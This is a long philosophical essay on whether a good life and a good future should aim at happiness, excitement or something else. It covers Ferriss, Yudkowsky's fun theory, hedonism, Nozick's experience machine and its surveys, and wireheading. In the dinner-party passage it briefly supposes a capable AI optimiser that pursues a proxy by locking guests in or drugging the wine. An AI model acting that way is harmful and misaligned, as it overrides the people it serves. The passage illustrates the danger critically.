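# Happiness, excitement or something else: what a good life and a good future should aim at

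## Where the question comes from and what "target" can mean

What a good life should aim at is one of the oldest questions in ethics, and psychologists now study parts of it with surveys and experiments. The usual answer is happiness, which philosophers commonly define as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. That differs from life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement that their life is going well. A doctor in a war zone may be satisfied with a life that feels dreadful most days. Other answers include excitement, absorption in difficult work, novelty, interest, and the view that no single aim is enough. The choice matters to a person deciding how to spend the next ten years, and even more to anyone who wants to describe a future far better than the present, because a mistake about the aim would affect the rest of the design.

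The idea that people should aim at excitement instead of happiness owes much of its popularity to *The 4-Hour Workweek* (2007), a guide by the American entrepreneur Tim Ferriss to building a small company that runs without its owner. Ferriss asks what would make the effort worthwhile if we reached all our goals. Five years earlier, he writes, he would have answered "happiness", but he has since decided that a bottle of wine can buy happiness and that the word has become vague through overuse. He sees boredom, not sadness, as the opposite of happiness, so he thinks people should chase excitement. Excitement is a pleasant feeling with high arousal, often in anticipation of something. Ferriss tells readers to ask "What would excite me?" instead of "What do I want?"

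Ferriss wrote *The 4-Hour Workweek* as if emailing two friends, not as philosophy. In *The 4-Hour Workweek Revisited* (Ferriss, 2018), an interview for the book's tenth anniversary, he recalled taking this approach after throwing away two failed drafts. One friend felt trapped in a company he had founded. The other worked at a bank and justified the hours by buying things he didn't need. "What would excite you?" is a decent question for those two. People had also paired boredom with excitement before Ferriss was born. Bertrand Russell titled a chapter of *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930) "Boredom and Excitement", and *Bertrand Russell on the Vital Role of Boredom* (Popova, 2015) presents him as puzzled that people so dread something they need.

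### How the remark entered fun theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, brought Ferriss's remark into a discussion of the far future. His *Existential Angst Factory*, from July 2008, took up the complaint that life is miserable because the universe is only a dance of atoms. He suspected that most people who make this complaint have an ordinary problem they have given up on. Somebody in a bad relationship, for example, goes skiing, eats chocolate and volunteers for a charity, but stays unhappy throughout and blames the universe. Yudkowsky then quoted Ferriss at length, calling the passage "an interesting fun-theoretic observation", though he wrote that he was no fan of Ferriss and did not endorse all of it. He took from it the pattern of people working hard on the wrong problem, and credited the passage with first leading him to that general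 idea.

The remark reappeared six months later, without a caveat, in *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which gives brief advice for imagining a world where people might actually want to live. The seventh law is a quotation from Ferriss (spelled "Ferris" in both posts). It omits the paragraph in which Ferriss calls excitement a practical synonym for happiness and "the cure-all", but keeps the claim about boredom, the question of what would excite me, and a line about doing interesting things instead of owning enviable ones. The law is therefore weaker than the original, and it would be a mistake to read it as Yudkowsky's conversion to excitement, since the other thirty laws cover much else.

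"Fun theory" is Yudkowsky's name for his inquiry into what would keep life worth living for people with very great power over their world and themselves. He had begun it long before he read Ferriss. In January 2002 Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, asked how much fun the universe holds, whether eternal life would be boring, and whether "blissing out" one's own pleasure centre is the highest form of existence. (The "Singularity" of the title is the hoped-for arrival of intelligence greater than human.)

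His answer on that page starts from a Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve the cube for the first time is fun. Solving another one may be relaxing, but to have the same kind of fun again, a person has to invent a new game with it. A cleverer mind runs out of new problems faster because it sees when two puzzles are really one, as with the ordinary cube and a four-dimensional version that a human would find entirely new. Yudkowsky argued that each step up in intelligence still opens more new problems than it closes. His evidence was the step from apes to humans, and he conceded that he lacked the mathematics to show that this generalises. He then proposed that endless fun could come from emotional involvement in an ever-growing space of new problems, with the rewards spread over the steps of a problem rather than saved for the end.

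At the start of the page he offers this as one sufficient kind of fun, leaving room for others, but further down he calls the condition "necessary and sufficient". His argument does nothing to support the stronger claim, but he needs only the weaker one, because a single inexhaustible and respectable kind of fun would defeat the objection that a very long life must end in boredom. He later marked the page as obsolete and pointed readers to a sequence of posts, most of which he wrote between December 2008 and January 2009.

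The question arises because imagined perfect worlds tend to be places where nobody would want to live. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), made the best-known complaint about this. He began from Christmas and Charles Dickens, whom he considered almost the only modern writer to depict happiness convincingly. He thought the usual Christian portrayal of heaven, with its gold and endless hymns, would attract nobody. Swift's wise horses, the Houyhnhnms, also bored him because, like the inhabitants of other utopias, they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss", a line Yudkowsky quotes in *Eutopia is Scary*. Yudkowsky argues in that post that authors with a cause to promote make their ideal world comforting and safe, when a really better world would unsettle a visitor from ours. He prefers the word "eutopia", an actually good place, to "utopia", which may be perfect only on paper.

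*Fun Theory*, the reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the sequence, reproduces Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking this is more than a problem for novelists. If no one can picture a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work towards one, and critics of life extension regularly cite endless boredom as a decisive argument against it. The distaste for utopias has also lasted. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recounts that people associated the idea of utopia with totalitarianism, and he suspects that almost nobody discusses the subject seriously.

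### Final value and three theories of well-being

Suppose Ruth takes up the cello at sixty. She pays a bus fare to get to her lesson, and she goes to the lesson to play better. Paying the fare has instrumental value, which means it is worth doing for what it brings. If somebody keeps asking "and what is that for?", Ruth will eventually run out of purposes, and whatever she names last has final value, which means it is worth having for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. Ruth may enjoy her friends for themselves and also find it useful that one of them owns a van.

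People disagree about what is worth pursuing for its own sake. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into three families.

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only final good and displeasure the only final bad. They would judge the cello by adding up how Ruth feels over the whole period. The scratchy hours of practice lower the total, and the evenings when it goes well raise it. On this view, the cello is better for her only if the total is higher than it would have been had she spent the time in her garden. Her skill and her new friends matter only insofar as they change that total.

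Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Suppose Ruth wants to play a Bach suite well. She plays it badly, but a kind teacher lies to her, and she goes home delighted and never learns the truth. A hedonist would find nothing wrong with her evening. A desire theorist would, because Ruth wanted to play well, not just to believe that she had. Many desire theorists count only the wants a person would keep if she knew the facts, since otherwise satisfying any craving or mistaken desire would count as making her life better.

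Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists typically include knowledge, friendship, achievement and the experience of beauty, and most also include pleasure. Suppose Ruth has stopped caring about music and turns up only because her sister paid for the year, but her playing improves anyway. An objective-list theorist can count that improvement as a gain for Ruth, while a desire theorist can do so only if it serves something else she wants. Objective-list theorists still face the difficulty of explaining why an item belongs on the list, and how something can be good *for* Ruth when she doesn't care about it.

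None of the three families of theory makes excitement an obvious candidate for the one thing worth having for its own sake. To a hedonist, excitement is one sort of pleasure, no better than an equally pleasant calm. A desire theorist could treat it as evidence of what Ruth wants, though people also get excited about things they turn out not to want. An objective list could include it, but its place beside friendship and knowledge would need some defence. This is a reason to ask whether Ferriss was talking about final value.

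### Four questions inside one

A target is whatever an agent uses to guide its choices. That definition is broad, and the question "Should we aim at excitement or happiness?" combines at least four separate questions. We can distinguish them with the example of a dinner party.

- **What is good in itself?** At the dinner, say, it is friends enjoying one another's company.
- **What should a person attend to when choosing?** The host should think about the soup and about who sits next to whom. A host who keeps checking whether everyone is enjoying themselves will probably make sure that they aren't.
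- **What sign shows that things are going well?** The guests are still talking at midnight.
- **What should an optimiser maximise?** An optimiser is anything that pushes a stated quantity as high as it can by whatever route works, a very capable AI being the extreme case. If the quantity is the hour at which the guests go home, the optimiser locks the front door.

The four answers differ even if everyone at the table agrees about what makes a good dinner. The guests' staying late was a good sign until something began to optimise for it. Replacing that sign with the feeling behind it doesn't help much, since an optimiser told to maximise enjoyment might drug the wine. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page warns against picking out one element of what people value and proposing to maximise it alone. Its example is wireheading, which means producing pleasure directly in the brain without the events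 that normally cause it. A person who follows "do what excites you" is also held back by other wants, a body that gets tired and friends who object, but an optimiser has none of these limits unless somebody supplies them.

Ferriss moves between the questions within a few lines. He says he is after "the actual objective", which sounds like final value. He then treats excitement, his "more practical" synonym for happiness, as a guide for choosing, and boredom, "the enemy", as more or less a warning sign. His advice makes most sense as a rule for choosing. Evidence that people who follow the rule end up worse off would then count against him, but the objection that excitement makes a poor final value, or that a machine maximising it would do something horrible, would not.

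Yudkowsky's 2008 post mostly treats feelings as signs. He argues that lasting misery usually points to a problem the sufferer has failed to identify. Several commenters replied that they could find no circumstance behind their depression, which in one case lasted from age eleven into the early twenties. Yudkowsky then added a note accepting that brain chemistry can be responsible in an otherwise fine life. Misery can therefore occur without the kind of problem it usually signals, but this tells us little about what is good in itself.

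### Why the long run matters

Excitement is an excellent target for a week's holiday, because the week ends before most people tire of surfing. Most of the difficulty comes with longer spans, which people are bad at imagining. According to *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a summary of the post that opened the main run of fun-theory writing, they picture the single moment of good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") rather than a typical day ten years later. Yudkowsky addresses the same error in the first of his thirty-one laws. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but they might not be much fun two months later.

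Ferriss has seen something similar happen to his own readers. In the 2018 interview he said that a great many people had built the self-running business he described, then handled the next stage badly. The celebration wore off, their friends were all at work, and they were lonely. He said he would now expand the chapter called "Filling the Void", which is about contributing to something beyond oneself, and make it mandatory reading. This is only his impression of readers and acquaintances, not a count, but he had reason to report the opposite. In the same interview he described happiness as inner peace, "feeling unconflicted and unanxious", which is very different from excitement.

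Ferriss has not withdrawn the older advice. In a podcast episode, *The 4-Hour Workweek* (Ferriss, 2024), he reissued the chapter that replaces "What do you want?" with a better question, as material that had stood the test of time. He did the same for "Filling the Void" in *The 4-Hour Workweek Principles* (Ferriss, 2025). The two chapters are compatible if excitement motivates a person to leave the office and something else has to occupy the next thirty years.

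Limits that no ordinary life would reach begin to matter over thousands of years. Yudkowsky's example in 2002 was food. Tastes, smells and textures combine into far more good meals than anyone could eat in eighty years, so a person who lives for good dinners need never repeat one. But the number is finite, and someone with unlimited time would eventually run out of new meals.

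## Is happiness the only thing worth having for its own sake?

"Happiness" can mean pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, or a good emotional state. Suppose a man waiting for a biopsy result is enjoying a very good pear. He would honestly say that his life as a whole is going well, since he likes his work and his children are thriving, but he has barely slept for a week from worry. He is happy in the first two senses but not the third.

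If happiness is a balance of feeling, the man's hours of dread probably outweigh his enjoyment of the pear. If it is life satisfaction, he is doing well. Daniel Haybron, an American philosopher, argues in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) for another sense, in which happiness is a person's emotional condition, meaning their moods and how readily they fall into good or bad ones. This condition includes ease, energy and cheerfulness. On this account, the pear doesn't make the man any happier, however much he enjoys it, because the enjoyment doesn't affect his mood. Excitement would count towards a person's energy, but an excited person can still be ill at ease.

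Life satisfaction is an odd candidate for the only thing worth having for its own sake. A person can judge her life in a few seconds, and may judge it favourably because she has learned to expect very little. Emotional condition is more plausible, and is probably a better guide to how somebody is doing than a running total of pleasures. But it leaves out shallow pleasures, and it is hard to see why they should count for nothing. Philosophers who hold that only happiness matters usually mean the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, and most of the arguments are about that.

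### The case for hedonism

The word "hedonism" is used for two claims, of which only the second is worth defending. Psychological hedonists think that people only ever pursue their own pleasure. Hedonists about well-being would judge Ruth's cello by how it makes her feel, but they needn't say anything about what people pursue. If somebody stays up all night over a proof for which a rival will take the credit, her behavior is hard for psychological hedonists to explain, whereas a hedonist about well-being can say that she has made a sacrifice.

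Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), called pain and pleasure our "two sovereign masters". He proposed to measure a pleasure by such things as its intensity, how long it lasts and how likely it is to lead to other pleasures, regardless of its source. Elsewhere he wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. This sounds crude, but it gives no one grounds to dismiss another person's pleasures as unworthy.

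Henry Sidgwick gave a more careful defence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He understood pleasure broadly, as any feeling that the person having it takes, at least implicitly, to be desirable. This includes the enjoyment of a hot bath and the satisfaction of finishing a proof. He asked readers to consider calmly whether something they prize, such as knowledge, would still be worth having apart from all its effects on anyone's consciousness. He thought it would not. He added that ordinary people admire knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness these tend to produce, which is what we'd expect if happiness were the source of their value. He acknowledged that some cultivated people seemed to judge otherwise.

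Hedonism can also explain what its rivals only list. A hedonist can say that friendship, knowledge, achievement and beauty appear on objective lists of goods because people normally enjoy them. A friendship that gives neither friend any pleasure, now or later, seems not worth keeping. Achievement is harder for hedonists to explain, because people still value it when it makes them miserable. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp suggested that this habit may go back to the unreflective practices of distant ancestors, in which case it is poor evidence that achievement is good in itself.

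All this rests on the idea that something can't be good or bad for you if it never affects your experience. Many people find this obvious until they consider an example. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several surveys on the subject, reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that people who aren't philosophers answer the general question confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks whether an insult behind your back, with no effect you ever notice, makes your life go worse. So the principle isn't a strong argument on its own, and both sides have turned to specific cases.

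### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky's case came out of a conversation he recalls in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a post on the site Read the Sequences. The futurist Greg Stock argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky said such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and the two men were surprised by each other's attitudes.

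They disagree about whether we should care about the things that make us happy apart from the happiness they bring. Yudkowsky grants that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about something other than happiness, and that legislators who outlawed oral sex would have done better to say "Hey, whatever turns you on." He also grants that people tend to do what makes them happy. But a regular consequence of our acts need not be our only reason for them. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, one consequence is that his head hurts less. He values that relief for its own sake, but he may also value it because he wants to finish the post.

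Anyone who wants to reduce all value to happiness therefore has to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any of our decisions. Showing that it is the most important consequence of every decision isn't enough. Yudkowsky credits this point to a paper by Sober and Wilson, though he isn't sure which one. He adds that if our own happiness were our only reason for acting, it would be difficult to explain how we could care about other people, except as sources of good feelings for ourselves.

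These are good points against psychological hedonism, but Sidgwick could accept them all. He could agree that scientists want discoveries for their own sake and still hold that the only good a discovery does the scientist is the pleasure it gives. When two things nearly always occur together, we can't tell which of them matters from cases where we have both. We need a case where we have only one, and the pill provides it by giving the scientist the joy without the discovery.

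Yudkowsky also tries the opposite separation, and thinks he would not value art that nobody ever saw, such as a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences. So he concludes that full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. Similarly, it would disturb him if people retreated into a "holodeck", a room that simulates a world, and fell in love with figures that have no minds, even if they never found out. He wouldn't go in himself, even if he could take a pill to forget that he had. He also cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because a hidden agent arranged it for them.

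If joy without a discovery keeps even a third of its value, though, a pill that gives ten times the joy is still better than making the discovery. Yudkowsky's "never" holds only if the joy is worth next to nothing without the discovery, and he doesn't argue for that. He also writes throughout about where he wants to steer the future, which is a broader question than what is good for the person who takes the pill. A hedonist could think that a pill-taker has an excellent life and still not want every scientist to take the pill, because then nobody would be working to cure malaria.

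### Nozick's machine

The pill is a smaller version of the best-known objection to hedonism. In "The Experience Machine", a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could give them any experience they liked. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you would believe it was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out.

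Nozick refined his thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). You now choose whether to spend the rest of your life in the machine. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and a random device can add uncertainty if you want some. Nozick asks whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

1. If nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we have no reason to refuse a machine that would make them feel better.
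2. The machine would make them feel better.
3. Most of us would refuse it, even when we understand how it works.
4. So something besides feeling matters to us.
5. The best explanation is that something besides feeling really is good for us.

Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that we can't deduce that a connection to reality is valuable in itself from the fact that most people value it. Most people value wealth too, and it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with somebody who doesn't. Nozick himself wanted the stronger conclusion that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. He held that we desire it because it is important.

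Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the machine. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no fact about whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the machine confines us to a world no deeper than people can build. He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would make you brave and kind, but you surely wouldn't use it and then climb into the tank. A result machine would make whatever difference to the world you would have made yourself. Something still seems to be missing, and Nozick suggested the problem is that all these machines live our lives for us.

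Nozick gave another example that involves no technology. In it, a child grows up to be very satisfied with her life, but her satisfaction depends entirely on deceptions. The critics who praise her paintings snicker behind her back, her husband has affairs, and her own children detest her. She never finds out. Few parents would call this a wonderful life for their child. According to Nozick, she wants her husband to be faithful, not just to take pleasure in his faithfulness, and she takes pleasure in it because she thinks he is faithful.

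Nozick also asked readers to draw a graph of happiness over a lifetime. Two lives can have the same total happiness, represented by the area under the curve, even if one slopes up and the other slopes down. Most of us would prefer the life that improves, even if it had slightly less happiness in total. A hedonist who counts only the total has to call that preference a mistake. I find this argument less persuasive than the example of the deceived daughter, because a person whose life is improving can look forward to better years, and it is difficult to imagine the two lives without adding that extra pleasure to one of them.

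Happiness can be important without being the only thing worth having for its own sake. Nozick thought it was "undeniably wonderful" and allowed that short visits to the experience machine might be fine. He wanted both happiness and a life to which it would be a fitting response.

Desire theorists usually suppose that the experience machine objection doesn't apply to their view, because a person who wants real friends wouldn't get them in the machine. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions this. One difficulty, which Buscicchi also raises, is that some people would like to plug in. Desire theorists seem to have to say that the machine would be good for these people, and anyone who thinks it is a bad life for everybody will find desire theory no better than hedonism on this point.

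### What people choose

For decades philosophers mostly accepted the third premise without testing it. Crisp recalls in the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick came along "and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish", and Weijers lists 28 authors, including Haybron, who treated Nozick's experience machine as a knock-down argument against hedonism.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed the experience machine story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you want to leave. De Brigard put the question to 72 undergraduates. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. Only 13% chose to leave when told that they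 were really inmates of a maximum security prison. Those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, we might expect nearly all of them to leave De Brigard's machine. De Brigard concluded that they value the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

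The samples were tiny. The 13% is three people out of 24, and if the groups were equal in size, the Monaco group and the group given no information differed by only one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives 13% as the result of the reversed scenario without mentioning the prison, which makes the effect of the reversal look much larger than it was. And if people prefer whatever life they already have, De Brigard's version biases them towards the machine, just as Nozick's biases them towards reality.

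Weijers tried to remove all the bias from the thought experiment. He surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality. Another 77 read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else, about 55% of these students chose the machine.

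The share in favour of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Weijers later attributed 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the pull of one's own present life, so status quo bias might explain anything from 12 to 24 points, a sizeable effect. In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he had called this bias the best explanation of why people stay out of the machine, but on these numbers it is only one of several.

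About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine didn't accept the terms of the thought experiment. They worried, for example, that the machine might break down. Weijers counted another tenth as overreacting, because they found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing, and I think he's right that objecting to it shouldn't count as a bias.

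Philosophers are little better at following the rules. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the story to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored part of the story or added to it. One philosopher, for example, said he would stay out because his girlfriend would be sad.

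People's answers also depend on how the pleasant experiences are delivered. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) offered people an experience machine, 29% accepted. When they offered a pill that produced the pleasant experiences, 53% accepted, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. A pill is more familiar than a tank, but it also leaves people in the real world. Somebody who takes the experience pill still sees the same kitchen and the same husband, but feels much better about them than the facts warrant. So the rise from 29% to 53% doesn't show that half of us are indifferent to reality. The result for the functioning pill suggests that people don't generally object to changing themselves with drugs.

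In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland found another gap in the case against Nozick. Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable than his life outside, so a student could send him there and still think that reality matters too. Rowland calls this pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that other things are good for us but pleasure is worth more than any of them. De Brigard's results fit this view, since 87% preferred the machine to a wretched real life in prison but only 50% preferred it to a delightful one in Monaco.

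To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and showed it to 81 people he recruited online. Seventy-three of them said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would want to tick. Rowland replies that people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote anything like that.

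If a real life and an illusory one are equally happy, anyone who gives hedonism less than a 100% chance of being true should choose the real one, in case reality matters too. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem. A person who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts would still pick the real life for Boris. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that few people are certain of hedonism, but rather weak evidence of how much they value reality. To learn that, we need cases where the real life is less happy. The Boris story is more informative here than Rowland's opponents or allies tend to notice, because about 45% of the students still thought a stranger would be better off with a much less enjoyable life, as long as it was real.

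It is also possible that the preference for the status quo isn't a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that leaving De Brigard's machine means leaving everyone you know, and it isn't irrational to want to keep your friends. Weijers (2018) explored this suggestion in *Experience machine experiments* with a survey that varied the relationships on offer. If Smith is right, that doesn't by itself support Nozick, because the friends people want to keep in De Brigard's story may be simulations. It would mean that we value particular attachments and care less than Nozick supposed about whether the friends are simulated.

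De Brigard (2025) maintains his position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to the list of things that may keep people out of the tank and pointing to users who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world. Second Life seems to me a poor parallel, because its users meet other real people there and the friendships they make are real.

Weijers concluded that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter, which seems about right. The third premise depends heavily on how one tells the story, so nobody should still call the argument decisive. But a divided vote doesn't help hedonists either, because they need a good reason to disregard the people who chose reality.

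### How hedonists explain the refusals

One such reason is that people refuse because of pleasure itself. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the tank. As Buscicchi notes, this relies on psychological hedonism, and the machine looks like a counterexample to that because people turn down the more pleasant option. A weaker version is believable, that people refuse because the idea of climbing into a tank is horrible. People avoid the dentist over milder distress. Nozick told his readers to ignore the moment of distress, but they may not have managed to.

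A better reply is that caring about reality is extremely useful for happiness. Somebody who didn't mind whether her brakes worked or her friends were loyal would not stay happy for long. A sensible hedonist would therefore bring up her children to care about the truth for its own sake, and the children would grow up to recoil from the machine, in the one case where recoiling costs them pleasure. (If pursuing happiness directly tends to backfire, that is one more reason to bring them up this way, and it leaves open what is good in itself.)

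I think the dispute depends on whether the story about useful habits discredits the intuition. That story explains the intuition without supposing that it is true, but we can tell the same sort of story about pleasure. Creatures that found food and warmth delightful left more descendants than creatures that didn't, which would explain why we are convinced that delight is good. If a useful origin discredits one conviction, it should discredit the other too, unless there is some difference between them. Hedonists have to answer that we know pleasure is good more directly, by feeling it, whereas we only believe that contact with reality is good. That answer mostly convinces people who are already hedonists.

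Moral feeling may also distort our judgments. Crisp asks us to compare two lives that feel identical, one that includes writing a real novel and making real discoveries, and one spent in a machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), reply that we favour the real life because it does some good in the world, which has no bearing on whether it is better for the person living it. This reply works well for scientific discoveries but less well for Nozick's deceived daughter, because her parents' discomfort isn't about what her paintings contribute to the world.

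Some people would choose to enter an experience machine. In the comments on Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's thirty-one laws, a reader called Mass_Driver would sign up "without much hesitation" if the machine worked as advertised. Another commenter imagined Abraham Lincoln choosing between fighting a bloody war to free the slaves and entering a machine to free them there without bloodshed, and asked whether the machine would be a more efficient means to his end or no means at all. It is plainly no means at all, but that shows only that Lincoln had an aim outside his own head, and hedonists about well-being never denied that people have such aims. A third reader would want to help a real friend who was hurting, and wouldn't accept a simulated friend as a substitute. If she were starting from nothing, though, she wouldn't mind if all her friends were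 simulated, provided they were as engaging as real ones.

Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, changed the theory instead. He treats pleasure as an attitude, taking pleasure *in* something, and one version of his theory gives more weight to pleasure in things that are true. The deceived daughter's pride in her paintings then counts for less than the pride of a painter whom people really admire. This gets the cases right, but it also means that two lives can feel exactly alike and differ in value. Anyone who accepts a theory of this kind has therefore conceded Nozick's main point, even if they still call the theory hedonism.

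### Wireheading and gradients of bliss

The experience machine simulates a varied life, with experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend. Wireheading provides only pleasure, by stimulating the brain directly. If an electrode gives more pleasure than anything else could, a hedonist about well-being has to say that it gives the best life. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't want to become "a pleasure center in a vat" because he wants a life complicated enough to be challenging, with actual complications and not just the feeling of them.

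Very few people seem to want a future in which everyone has constant pleasure and nothing else. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives a constant high, something like heroin, with no virtual world attached, and asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to one. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. The result bears directly on what would happen if an optimiser were told to maximise happiness, but it is weaker evidence about what is good for a person, because "a good future for everyone" is partly a moral question. Some participants may also have pictured boredom, which the scenario excludes, or the squalor in which heroin addicts often live.

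The traditional way to avoid endorsing the electrode is to rank pleasures. John Stuart Mill distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones, and thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Nozick complained that nobody had drawn the distinction adequately, and that even an adequate distinction would leave open how much lower pleasure outweighs a little of the higher sort, and what single goal would determine the answer.

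In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish suffering and replace it with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". Suppose a person's feelings now run from −10 to +10. Holding her at a constant +10 would be wireheading, and she would have no more reason to get up than to stay in bed. Pearce would instead move the whole range up, so that a bad afternoon might be +60 and a wonderful one +90. She would still enjoy a good novel more than a dull one, and would still give up on the dull one. A signal that didn't feel unpleasant would protect her from harm as pain does now. Because her feelings would still respond to events, she could have real friends, pursue real projects and notice when they were going badly.

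This is a large improvement on the electrode. It preserves motivation and variety, which are the first things people find missing from wireheading, and it doesn't put anyone in a tank. But it's uncertain whether it would work. A dip from +90 to +60 may be enough to make somebody switch novels, but it might not make her pull her hand off a hot stove as quickly as agony does, so the signal that replaces pain would have to be very good.

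But the proposal doesn't rescue hedonism. If only the balance of feeling counts, a constant +100 is better for a person than a life between +60 and +90. A hedonist can then recommend the gradients only as a means, because people who live on them will keep the hospitals running. Anyone who thinks the varied life is better in itself values something besides the amount of pleasure. This objection applies less to Pearce than to most, since he cares above all about ending suffering and doesn't need to maximize pleasure.

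Nozick's wish for happiness to be a fitting response also has some force here. A widow whose worst day is +60 would attend her husband's funeral in a better mood than anyone now alive has ever experienced. Pearce could say that she would still miss him, and that it would be the lowest day of her life. Many people will feel that this isn't enough, and that she would lose part of what it is to love someone. Some of the 53% who would take Hindriks and Douven's pill may disagree.

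## Why happiness fades and whether pursuing it backfires

Even if pleasure is the only thing good in itself, aiming at it could still be a bad idea. Trying to be happy might make people less happy, and any happiness they gain might fade. These are practical objections to using happiness as a guide for choosing, and a hedonist has as much reason to worry about them as anyone else.

### The paradox of hedonism

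John Stuart Mill's father brought him up to work for the greatest happiness of everyone. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalls asking himself at the age of twenty whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He had to answer no, and he fell into a long depression. He came out of it still convinced that happiness was the end of life, but he now thought that people reach it only by focusing on something else, such as the happiness of others or an art they love. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. Ferriss started from almost the same question, but instead of deciding, like Mill, that he had been aiming at happiness too directly, he decided that he had been aiming at the wrong feeling.

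Sidgwick named this problem the paradox of hedonism and explained it differently. He argued that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. A scholar who reads only for enjoyment won't get much of it, because the enjoyment comes from curiosity about the subject. Mill's advice is to stop checking how happy you are, but Sidgwick's account implies that this isn't enough, because you also need to care about things other than your own happiness.

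Sidgwick called the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible person who wants pleasure will avoid thinking about that aim much of the time, but he didn't conclude that the pursuit is futile. An insomniac who tries to fall asleep will probably stay awake and would do better to read a boring book, but that doesn't make sleep worthless or mean she was wrong to want it. In the same way, happiness can be what makes a life good even when the person isn't thinking about it.

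In 1984, the American philosopher Peter Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist" who spends time with friends because he likes them, without thinking about his own happiness. He would, however, change his way of life if it stopped making him happy. This answers the objection that pursuing happiness is self-defeating, but it may not satisfy his friends, since he might leave if they became a burden.

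### Experiments on trying to be happy

Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested the paradox in 2003 by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which isn't obviously cheerful or sad. Listeners told to make themselves as happy as possible ended up in a worse mood than those given no instruction. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues point out that the experiment appeared only as part of a book chapter, that the instruction was blunt enough for people to guess its purpose, and that mood was measured only by self-report. It may also be difficult to cheer up on command while listening to this piece.

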